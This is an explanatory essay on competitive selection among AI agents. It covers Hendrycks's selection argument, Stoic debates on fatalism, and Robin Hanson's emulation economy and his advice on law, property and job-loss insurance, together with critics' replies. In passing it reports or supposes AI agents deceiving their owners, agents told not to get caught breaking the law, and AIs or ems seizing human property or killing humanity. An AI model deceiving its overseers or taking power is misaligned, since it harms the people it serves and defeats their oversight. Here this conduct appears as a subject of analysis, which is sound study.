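# Fatalist and adaptive responses to competitive selection among AI agents

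## Selection among AI agents, and four ways to respond to it

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a bank account, with little supervision. By late 2026 developers sell such agents to ordinary subscribers and companies, and use them for much of their own programming. Some writers, above all the economist Robin Hanson, expect competition among future agents, and among the firms and states that run them, to decide which agents and values last, whatever people now prefer. They conclude that people would do better to adapt, to look after those who will be alive soon, or to work on the competition's starting conditions. Some reach this conclusion because they believe nobody can stop the competition. Hanson reaches it because he thinks people might one day manage to stop it, and he worries that they will. Opponents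 of both views want people to try to stop the competition or change what it rewards.

### What selection needs

In selection, variants that copy themselves or grow faster come to make up more of a population, which need not be alive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) applies to AI three conditions that go back to the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, inheritance (which Hendrycks calls "retention") and unequal success.

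Variation means that members of a population differ in ways that affect how well they do. AI agents differ because companies choose different models for different jobs and users give them different goals and limits. In one of Hendrycks's examples, most firms tell their agents not to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its agent not to get caught.

Inheritance means that later members resemble the ones they came from. Software inherits traits more faithfully than any animal does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate copying mistakes. Developers also retrain models, which preserves most of a model's abilities and changes the rest, providing both inheritance and new variation. Inheritance can also happen through imitation, when a company with a weak agent copies the design of a stronger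 one.

Unequal success means that some variants end up with more copies, more computing power or more money to manage. This can happen even if no agent wants descendants. At present, customers and developers do most of the selecting, by buying more of the agents that do the job cheaply and replacing those that don't.

Selection among agents could also be quick. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and software could pass through several generations in minutes, or millions in a human lifetime. It could reach that pace in a future where AIs build their own successors, but human developers still take months to produce a new model.

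### How a small difference in growth adds up

Take two lineages, each consisting of an agent with all its copies and successors. Let their resources grow at steady rates r1 and r2. The ratio between them after a time t is then

R1(t) / R2(t) = [R1(0) / R2(0)] × exp((r1 − r2)t).

The starting sizes are a fixed multiplier, but the difference in growth rates is in the exponent, so its effect grows for as long as the competition lasts.

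Suppose two lineages start at equal size and one grows 5% more slowly, completing 95 doublings while its rival completes 100. It is then 2⁹⁵/2¹⁰⁰, or 1/32, of the rival's size. How long this takes depends on how fast the economy doubles. In *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, Hanson tells David Wright that the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, so 100 doublings would take 1,500 years. He expects a doubling every few months or less in an economy run by emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. If the economy doubled monthly, the same fall to 1/32 would take about 8 years. With a 1% gap, it would take 500 doublings, which is 7,500 years at today's pace and about 42 years at the monthly one.

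A head start makes little difference. If the slower lineage began a thousand times larger, a 5% gap would still erase its lead in about 200 doublings.

These calculations assume constant growth rates, but 100 doublings multiply an economy by about 10³⁰, so physical limits might well intervene first. The slower lineage in the example also grows enormously, though its share of the economy falls. Bostrom distinguishes between a type of agent that loses its resources to competitors and dies out, and one that survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. He regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because the faster growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that agents with richer lives could have put to better use. Someone who cares mainly that a good life continues somewhere may find a small share of a vast economy acceptable. But Bostrom also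 doubts that the slower group could keep its property forever against much stronger neighbours, and once total resources stop growing, the group's resources would shrink as its share fell.

### The argument in steps

The case for putting effort elsewhere has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition among agents will persist.
2. Competition rewards some traits over others.
3. The traits it rewards are not the ones we value.
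4. No one can stop this process or change what it rewards.
5. So effort should go elsewhere.

A very long record supports premise 1. Hanson notes in the interview with Wright that organisms have competed for billions of years, and he treats competition as one of the most robust tools for predicting strange societies. Competition looks less harsh in the recent past. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and seem to accept some economic disadvantage as a result. Assadi gives two reasons why competition may not stay this weak. First, income per person is now far above subsistence, but population growth could bring it back down if there is a limit to the wealth that people can draw from fixed resources. Second, technology now changes so fast that the institutions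 best suited to one stage have no time to spread before the next stage arrives, but they will have time if change slows.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2 as stated, but it leaves open whether the same traits win from every starting point, and a good deal depends on the answer.

Premise 3 has a historical precedent in farming. In Assadi's account, farmers got more food from the same area of land than hunter-gatherers could, supported larger populations, and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if asked. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition, so premise 3 needs its own argument.

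Bostrom describes two ways competitive selection among AI agents could go badly. In one, digital minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because those that keep arithmetic, language or planning for themselves are less efficient, until no conscious being remains. In the other, the workers are conscious but spend their whole existence on repetitive drudgery, because humour, love and play no longer help them compete. Bostrom doubts, but cannot rule out, that play and art would survive among AIs for the same reason they have partly survived among humans, which is that they advertise hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, which copied minds would not need, and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly would learn about it more efficiently than by reading its poems. He argues that past progress gives no assurance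 against either future, though he does not claim that either is likely.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is ambiguous. Hanson supports something like it by arguing that no one has ever chosen the large-scale course of history. "Humanity has not been driving the train," he tells Wright. In his account, many people act for local reasons, and the results add up to a world that nobody planned or voted on. He expects this to continue. But this is a claim about what people have done and will probably do, which is much weaker than "no one can".

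### Fatalism, determinism and the doctor

Fatalism here means the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Philosophers also use the word for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. In ordinary speech it often means only resignation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, finds the idea that action has no influence on any future event "barely coherent" on its face, and suspects that people who voice it are simply expressing resigned acceptance. Fatalism makes more sense when applied to a single outcome, such as death, which happens to everyone whatever they do.

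Determinism is a different thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines as the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. That includes human decisions, which in turn affect what happens later. So a determinist can believe both that the future of AI is already fixed and that it depends on what legislators, engineers and customers do.

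The "idle argument", which Cicero reports in *De Fato* (in the translation on the Logic Museum website), shows what goes wrong when people confuse the two. According to the argument, if you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is your fate will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero explains that philosophers called the argument idle because anyone who obeyed it would never do anything. The argument works just as well without the word "fate" if we suppose that "you will recover" has been true, or false, from all eternity.

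Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, but he denied that every fated outcome comes about whether or not people act. He said that some outcomes are simple and happen whatever a person does, while others are fated together with the actions that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. In the same way, a patient's recovery and the call to the doctor may be "co-fated", with the recovery happening because of the call. A recovery can be causally determined even if the patient would have died without treatment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains.

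Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a certain day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this a poor choice, since the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example would have been that he will die at some time. The same mistake is easy to make about AI agents. That some agents will outgrow others may well be a simple outcome, but that deceptive agents will outgrow honest ones looks like a joined one, since it depends on which agents people buy, what courts punish and how well anyone can detect when an agent is lying to its owner.

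Chrysippus's reply shows that effort can make a difference in a determined world, but not that anyone could have made a different effort. The sceptic Carneades pressed that point, arguing that if a chain of earlier causes produces everything, nothing is in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the idle argument as a fair objection to the Stoics. Chrysippus's narrower conclusion is enough for the practical question about AI, because even if the future is fixed, that gives no reason to stop calling doctors.

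The preceding argument does not refute coordination fatalism, the view that people could change the outcome by acting together but never will. Two of Bostrom's arguments make this view plausible. He points out that if only some agents hold back while others maximise their growth, the ones that grow will prevail, so restraint by a few has no lasting effect. He also describes a million people who all want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future. Each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so the worthwhile lives they all wanted are lost.

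Whether such cooperation ever happens is a historical and political question that logic will not settle. Believing that it never happens also makes it less likely, because governments that expect a treaty to fail put less effort into negotiating one.

Hanson predicts that people will continue not to choose their future over the next century or so. But he tells Wright that humanity may acquire enough foresight and coordination to stop deep change, which he considers a danger. He is therefore not a strict fatalist, or consistently a coordination fatalist, and an argument that begins "no one can stop it" does not quite match his view.

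### The four responses

People who respond with resignation accept all four premises and give up. Those who respond with welcome dispute premise 3 and hold that whatever wins the competition is worth having. Bostrom counters the idea that the fitter deserve to inherit the world with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than its victims, but its victory would not be a good thing.

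Adapters accept that competition will continue and that no one will stop it, and they try to help people, or some of what people value, fare well under it. Caring for the welfare of those alive in the near future is a form of adaptation, because it can do good even if the long-run forecast is right. Adapters accept the argument's conclusion, though many soften premise 3 because they expect the winners to keep more of what we value than in the gloomier forecasts.

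Shaping initial conditions means influencing the agents, values, laws and shares of resources with which the competition begins. Its supporters dispute a strong reading of premise 2, that the same traits win from any starting point. But under the growth formula, a larger starting share cannot by itself offset a lasting difference in growth rates. Supporters therefore have to show that early agents can change those rates, or that the competition will stop before faster-growing agents overtake them.

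Those who favor intervention reject premise 4 and try to stop selection or change which traits it favors. Their methods range from designing individual agents, through ordinary regulation, to establishing a single global authority.

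## The emulation economy: Robin Hanson's forecast of a competitive future

In his most detailed forecast, *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) supposes that engineers learn to make brain emulations, or "ems", by scanning a brain's cells and their connections. An em remembers a human life, and someone could talk with it and persuade it to do useful work. Hanson then applies standard physics, economics and sociology to a world where ems are cheap, mostly assuming competitive markets with little regulation. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, he is looking for "what is likely to happen if no special effort is made to avoid it". He therefore assumes, without trying to prove it, that nobody stops the competition.

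### From one scanned brain to a new economy

With ems, a company that wants a thousand programmers could find one excellent programmer and run a thousand copies instead of finding a thousand people, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains in a 2016 review of the book. Labour supply becomes elastic, meaning that a small rise in pay brings in a very large number of extra workers. According to Hanson, this requires that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

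Wages then fall, because as long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by copying it, and each new copy lowers pay slightly. Hanson expects that once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Skilled ems would earn little more than others, because a brilliant lawyer costs no more to copy than anyone else. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

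This is Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages sink to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's and a harsh critic of the book, accepts this part of its reasoning. He wrote on Econlib that Malthus's model has failed for biological humans for centuries but finally fits minds that can be copied like software.

Copying also lets a few people's copies fill most jobs. Because the best worker for a job can be copied as many times as needed, employers don't have to settle for someone even slightly worse. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand very smart, conscientious and productive people. They would tend to be workaholics, and might work 12 hours of each day they experience.

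Employers would also select for attitudes. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that most ems at any moment will be "spurs", copies that an em splits off for a few hours' work and that then end or retire to a much slower speed. Ems who regard this as dying would refuse to do it, while those who regard it as forgetting an afternoon would agree and soon have millions of copies. This would change the typical attitude to death a great deal, even if no individual changed their mind.

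The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson expects typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than humans, so a calendar year would feel like a thousand years to them. Their population would quickly grow toward trillions.

Growth speeds up because factories can now make workers as well as machines. Ems can be made "as fast as you can crank them out", Hanson explains on The Jim Rutt Show, whereas a human takes decades to raise and train. He estimates the new growth rate in two ways. The first is based on how long today's factories need to produce machines equal to their own, which he puts at one to three months. The second extrapolates from history. According to his *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the human population doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 1,000 years after it, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years.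 Using those rounded numbers, another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The book's own calculation gives a week to a month, and Hanson settles on a month.

Humans could no longer earn wages in this economy, but they would own much of it at the start. Hanson expects most humans to retire comfortably on their investments, though their share of the fast-growing economy would shrink. The era might last only one or two calendar years before a stranger one replaces it.

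### Bottlenecks, slavery and the minds of ems

Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning laws, scarce natural resources or any crucial task that ems do badly could slow growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles delayed those jumps until people overcame them, and the first city or nation to do so might now dominate the world. Caplan answers that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, and that even if ems arrive, one in a million is a generous estimate of its odds.

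Two past jumps are little evidence of a pattern, and Hanson calls the historical estimate a weak clue. But his forecast about wages and selection doesn't depend on the economy doubling monthly. An em economy that doubled every two years would favour the same workers, only more slowly.

Caplan's other main objection is that he sees no reason why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. In a later post, Caplan (2016) argues that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. Most people would not see an em as human, so the law would not protect it. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Owners could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to learn exactly what an em is capable of, then threaten every other copy with pain if it did worse. Caplan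 adds that docile slaves are more profitable, because owners do not have to spend resources frightening them. He would still welcome this future, because he doubts that ems would be conscious and expects humans to be rich.

Hanson doesn't rule out slavery among ems, but he replies that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He argues that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody gets their best work by torturing them. A slave owner would also have little to gain, because wages would be close to the cost of running an em. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

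Caplan responds that the research Hanson relies on studied workers who were free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists quickly built a bomb under threat of death. This is a single case, as Caplan admits, but it is relevant because it involves creative work by people who could not leave. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, judged some of Hanson's statements about the history of slavery simply wrong. Caplan's claim that owners would have excellent information is doubtful. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that a human owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them only every three or four years of their time, about as often as the owners of sailing ships heard from crews on the longest voyages.

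A small test showed how much of the book depends on this dispute. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan concluded that Hanson was "80% wrong". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan had picked, as misreadings or side issues, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's premise that ems would be robot-like, and without that premise the figure drops to 31%.

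The two also disagree about how good an em's life would be. Hanson stresses that "poor" ems need never feel hunger, sickness or dirt, and would spend their leisure in spectacular virtual worlds. In a review titled *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor suggests that ems could as plausibly be called rich people with high living expenses. Caplan replies to Hanson that owners could simulate hunger and pain whenever they found it useful. Whether they would do so depends again on what motivates skilled workers.

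The comfortable retirement Hanson describes for humans is not assured. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%, assuming about a hundred em generations a year. With 25-year generations at a thousand times human speed, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be about 18%. Hanson answers that he offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. Commenting on Caplan's account of their October 2016 debate, he said he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30% at most.

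Alexander worries that ems would not stay human for long. Hanson allows for small adjustments to em minds, including some that suppress sexual desire. Alexander expects employers to go much further, using permanent simulated stimulants and direct control of their workers' reward centres until ems think only about the task and have no desire to think about anything else. He considers such a world close to his "Ascended Economy", in which automated companies make goods for other automated companies and no part of the chain serves a human purpose.

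In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that human habits exist because they were useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex can help people form and maintain relationships, which matter for getting ahead at work. He also notes that Alexander, who has a demanding medical job and still writes long essays often, is the sort of person an em economy would copy.

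This reply is good for the early em era, when nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. It is weaker for later periods, because the evidence comes from workers employers could not modify. A modification that kept the benefit of breaks but removed the need for them would spread quickly through a population of copies. Hanson says he is not trying to offer long-term assurances.

### The end of the dream time

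Seven years before the book, Hanson argued in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that modern prosperity is temporary. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth on that scale seems impossible, so population growth could eventually overtake income growth.

Hanson's prediction of poverty depends on differences in fertility as well as the limit on growth. People in rich countries have fewer children, but groups such as the Hutterites, a communal Christian group, grow much faster. If their descendants keep having large families, they will eventually make up most of the population, which will grow until income per person is near subsistence. The argument fails if enough of those descendants choose smaller families, or if, as Hanson allows, "strong central controls" prevent the growth.

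Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because wealth lets people act on false beliefs and values that do not help them survive or reproduce. A poor farmer who makes a bad mistake may starve, but a rich society can survive spending heavily on medicine that does not make people healthier. Low fertility is his clearest example. He expects behaviour to become adaptive again, among descendants who are poor but basically happy. In 2024 he wrote that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful that return might be.

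The essay is less fatalistic than its title suggests. Hanson thinks a few choices made during the dreamtime, perhaps about nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots", could permanently change our descendants' options.

### The race across the galaxy

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had already worked out what selection might do over much longer periods, and the 2008 chapter retells the argument without most of the mathematics. He imagines colonists spreading out from Earth. Useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, with near-empty space between them. A colony sends out "seeds", somewhere between a pollen grain and a battleship in size. Each surviving seed builds a new colony, which sends out more seeds. He assumes that everyone has the same technology, which has stopped improving, and that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives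 first.

Let x be the distance a seed travels, and T the time from one colony's founding to the next, including both growth and flight. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive. Colonists at the very front must follow the strategy that

maximises x / T, subject to N / A ≥ 1.

Suppose colonies at the front each left two surviving successors. Some could then launch a little earlier or aim a little further, still leave at least one successor, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until colonies at the front left just one surviving successor on average and no faster strategy remained. A colony that spends resources on comfort, art or conservation launches fewer seeds or launches them later, so it falls behind. The colonies at the front therefore end up devoted purely to expansion, whether or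 not anyone wants that life.

Selection is weaker behind the front. Most colonists who fall behind gamble on catching up, and may leave the region looking as if a wildfire had passed through. A few might stay and develop what is left. In the chapter, Hanson assumes that anyone attacking a settled oasis would lose more than they gained, so those who stay can keep their territory indefinitely. Selection acts only weakly against leaving such people behind, and their character could be "somewhat arbitrary". The values of most of the settled galaxy might therefore depend on who happened to stop where.

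The race also depends on a lack of coordination at the start. If a stable central government kept all colonists to one standard personality for a million years, and that personality wanted slow expansion, they would expand slowly. But once enough varied colonists are far enough away, threats from the centre can no longer reach them.

Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. The number of generations is one of the weaker assumptions. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes many short hops, which give selection many chances to act. Hanson also assumes that no voyage of a million light-years can be both reliable and rapid. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts the short hops with long-range voyages that use limited resources and involve few generations, where competition might favour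 different strategies.

### What remains of the forecast without ems

Hanson expected ems well before other forms of capable AI. When he informally asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries, while he thought ems could arrive within about a century. Alexander objected that AI researchers in published surveys expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and that engineers usually build a machine for a job long before they can copy the biology that does it. Alexander was right about the order, since machine learning has produced agents that do a good deal of skilled office work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

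Hanson's argument that copying makes labour abundant also applies to AI agents, because it requires the worker to be software, not human. His condition that ems be willing to be copied is unnecessary here, since developers do not ask a model whether it wants to be copied. Prices should still move toward running costs where developers compete, though a developer with a much better model than its rivals can charge more. The developer keeps the extra money, since the agent earns no wage.

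Human wages could fall as well. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do almost any human job, might cause this. If AI workers multiply much faster than railways and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less to output, and wages crash. The bottlenecks that make Caplan doubt monthly growth would make this worse.

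Hanson says in *Human Legacies* that an economy run by ordinary robots might double every month. Human income would then have to come from assets, and people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. But this forecast is for a time when robots do nearly all jobs. Today's agents still rely on people to build their data centres and power plants, so the growth forecast remains untested. The arguments about the dreamtime and the galaxy do not depend on ems.

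The human character of em workers doesn't carry over to AI agents. Hanson's answer to Alexander relied on minds that came from human brains and were too complex to redesign, while developers routinely retrain AI models. AI agents don't belong to clans of copies descended from one person, and they have no particular reason to need friends or rest. Hanson also thought that people could influence an em future by being scanned, and that ems would fit into existing firms, cities and laws. He expected a direct move from humans to ordinary robots to be more jarring, with existing institutions more likely to be replaced wholesale and people alive today having less effect on what follows.

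## Hanson's advice: accept changing values, secure law and property

Hanson forecasts what will happen if nobody stops the competition, and most of his advice is about how to live well in that case. He thinks people worry too much about what AIs and distant descendants will value. He would rather people asked whether those minds will obey laws that also protect humans, and whether humans will own enough to live on once humans can't earn wages.

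### Values have always changed

Hanson (2025) made the case about values most compactly in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, expect advanced AI to kill everyone. As Hanson restates their core argument, it is hard to predict what a mind will want in new surroundings, even if you know how evolution or training shaped it. For instance, it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Today's AIs could likewise end up wanting almost anything, the argument goes, and once they are powerful enough they will kill us to get it.

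Hanson objects that every step of this argument also applies to human descendants. Selection and culture will change them, we can't predict what they will want, and they will be far more powerful than anyone who remains like people today. If the argument is sound, we should expect them to kill anyone who has not changed, and we should prevent them from existing. Few people feel that way about their great-grandchildren, which Hanson takes as a sign that much of the fear of AI is fear of any changed future.

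Some people Hanson has talked to accept the parallel but say that AI will change faster, or that its desires are easier to reshape than ours. He answers that culture makes humans very pliable too, and that clock time matters less than how much the creatures experience. His answer about speed applies better to distant generations than to people alive now. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that in a fast-growing AI economy, living humans might see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

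Hanson also doubts that training tells us nothing about an AI's later preferences. Readers of a repost argued about this. Falk Lieder thought a taste for ice cream was predictable, because brains detect useful things by a few rough signs, which a new food can share. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism that way. He thinks developers can expect training to misfire but often can't predict how.

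Hanson gives his historical evidence in conversations he recorded in 2023 with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases these conversations at length in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson tells Grace that attitudes to gender, family, work and religion have all changed a great deal. He says farming taught people to accept hierarchy and obedience, and that as people have grown rich they have partly returned to the habits of foragers, at least outside work. Grace suggests that core values, such as wanting to be happy, have stayed the same. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

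Mowshowitz thinks most ancient Greeks or Egyptians would approve of much in the modern world once the shock wore off, and not only because of its medicine and houses. He thinks that on reflection they would endorse most of our values, including the rejection of slavery. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits might happily stop on learning that there were none. Hanson replies that they would still mind some changes, such as the loss of their gods, less respect for elders and family lines, and more self-indulgence. He adds that argument rarely changes anyone's values, and that people instead go along with changes in the world.

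The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. But if Hanson is right that they would hate our values even after full reflection, we should expect to hate our descendants' values even after understanding them perfectly. Anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to control it more. Our relief that the Greeks didn't control us isn't evidence either way, because nearly every creature is glad of the process that gave it its values, and even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be.

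The history therefore supports Hanson's argument less than he hopes. If past people would come to accept our values, then past change was milder than the change Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If they never would, their example gives us a reason to worry about future changes in values.

### AIs as descendants

Hanson can accept strange AIs because he counts them as descendants. Developers train them on human writing and sell them to human customers, so he expects them to inherit much of what we care about, including our quarrels. He tells Aaronson that people compare today's humans with the strangest AIs of the far future, though humans would be strange by then too.

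Hanson describes a preference for humans over AIs as a kind of partiality, and asks which kinds help a lineage last. Favouring your family promotes your genes, and favouring your region promotes both your genes and your ideas. Favouring people on Earth over people in space promotes neither, since any settlers would come from Earth, and keeping them home only keeps the lineage small. Hanson thinks favouring biological minds is the same mistake. Mowshowitz objects that AIs will never carry our genes. Hanson replies that they can carry our ideas and institutions, such as democracy, but Mowshowitz doubts that anyone knows how to make sure they do.

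Aaronson objects that we can learn from evolution which partialities spread, but deciding which ones to have takes moral reasoning. He also distinguishes wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to survive. Many more people would defend the second wish, and it is enough to justify fearing an AI that might kill everyone.

Grace fears a future run by processes that feel nothing and only make some number go up. Hanson suggests that customers would pay more, perhaps at least 5%, for AIs that seem to have experiences, and that the easiest way to build such an AI may be to give it real ones. Grace thinks people might actually prefer a cook or chauffeur with no inner life. Even if Hanson is right about customers, a good imitation would sell just as well, because customers can only pay for what they can detect.

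In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson denies that AIs are more likely than future humans to murder and steal, or to have values that make the future worthless, and concludes that any extra fear of AIs is bias toward one's own group. Companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy, but Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer from this that AIs will have values like ours. Hanson concedes in Quillette that AIs might act strangely in unusual situations, or deceive people when they can get away with it. He replies that humans do this too, and that employers handle it by testing and monitoring them. He relies more on law than on the AIs' good character.

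### Law before shared values

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports asking his students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted short, stupid, easily killed robots that would stay weak and lower in status. Experts at a workshop that week were happy with powerful robots, provided they had the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing.

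Hanson compares choosing what robots to live with to choosing a new country when you must leave your own. You would want people who valued your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, and you would be unlikely to consult a survey of their values. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, Hanson says, people should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, like good immigrants. Once robots far surpass humans, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson expects humans' "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in a vast, rich and very strange economy.

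The next year, Hanson defended the idea in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He argued that our ancestors feared strangers because they could keep the peace only with people they knew, but that trade, contracts and treaties now work between people who share few values. He saw two other reasons to fear richer neighbours, who may outbid you for scarce things such as a sea view, or may go to war or steal. Similar values don't prevent outbidding, and make it worse if everyone wants the same view. Against war and theft, he recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions. Robots that need the courts to settle disputes among themselves can't easily wreck those courts to rob humans.

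Grace, who has also written about the choice between law and values, accepts part of this. She argues that an AI that wants you to flourish would in principle be far better than one that merely trades with you, but that outsiders can more easily tell whether a mind cleverer than they are broke a simple rule than what it wants. People already treat companies this way, because it is hard to check whether a firm gave its staff proper breaks and practically impossible to check whether it sincerely weighed their interests. She agrees only if no single AI quickly becomes stronger than the rest of society, since nobody could enforce a rule against such an AI and its values would then matter most.

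Aaronson disagrees more sharply. He argues that a Jewish family considering a move back to Europe in the 1930s would have been unwise to look only at the laws of the time, because law and culture change together. He doubts that any law will protect people from a group that is powerful enough and has alien enough values. Hanson points to large corporations, which he thinks competition and law keep in line, whatever their employees value. Aaronson answers that a corporation has a chief executive and a board whom others can blame and punish. Hanson says the same would hold for AIs if the law made them accountable, and that people know many ways to do this but haven't yet chosen one.

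### Insurance, liability and savings

For years Hanson has called insurance against sudden mass job loss the most obviously helpful response to advanced AI. In his Overcoming Bias post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he complains that he has never persuaded anyone who worries about AI to set it up.

Someone must first define the event that triggers a payment. He suggests a fall in labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, by some fixed date. A fund then buys assets A that should keep their value whether or not this event E happens, such as index funds of the world's stocks, bonds and property. It splits each asset into two certificates. One turns into the asset if E happens by the date, and the other turns into the asset if it doesn't. Workers buy the first kind and investors the second. Exactly one of the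 two will pay, so their prices must satisfy

p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E).

If a $100 asset splits into certificates that sell for $4 and $96, the prices imply a roughly 4% chance of mass job loss. The fund already holds the assets, so no insurer can go bankrupt when everyone claims at once. Hanson prefers this to a basic income paid from local taxes because the AI industry may end up in a few places, leaving other governments with little to tax.

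Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At a fair price, that premium buys a payout of around $30,000, or one year's wages. Someone who will never work again needs much more, unless the assets soar in value once robots do the work, which they might. The insurance also wouldn't pay out if the same jobs disappeared more slowly, over 25 years. Mowshowitz complained that mass unemployment could damage society in ways that would hurt insured people too. Hanson answered that there will be less damage if more people have insurance.

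Hanson relies mainly on the incentives of AI companies to prevent their AIs from misbehaving. In Quillette he compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. The makers and their customers suffer most of the harm, so they have good reason to test for problems. Where outsiders might suffer more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. Damages deter a company only if it could be sued and made to pay afterwards, so these measures would do little to prevent a disaster large enough to destroy the courts.

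Hanson also advises against enslaving AIs that could plausibly resent it. A revolt could be terribly destructive, and leaving these AIs free would cost humans little, because AIs' wages would barely exceed their running costs. Humans could do well enough by owning other things.

How well people would do depends on how much they spend. Suppose the economy doubles every month, as in Hanson's forecast, and a household's investments keep pace, but it spends 1% of its wealth each month. After a year, the household would be about 3,600 times richer, but its share of the world's wealth would have fallen by 11%. Hanson thinks mostly about absolute wealth, since that buys food and medicine. The household's share also matters when it competes with everyone else for land, energy and political influence.

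### Why legacies are hard to leave

Hanson's modest aims for the far future come partly from doubt about how much anyone can affect it. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* asks the reader to imagine standing in a river and trying to influence someone miles downstream. Splashing or heating the water does nothing, because small disturbances fade as the river flows. Even a dam may only hold the water back until it overflows. Societies have similar stable patterns. If one more sandwich shop opens, another soon closes, so the number of shops stays the same.

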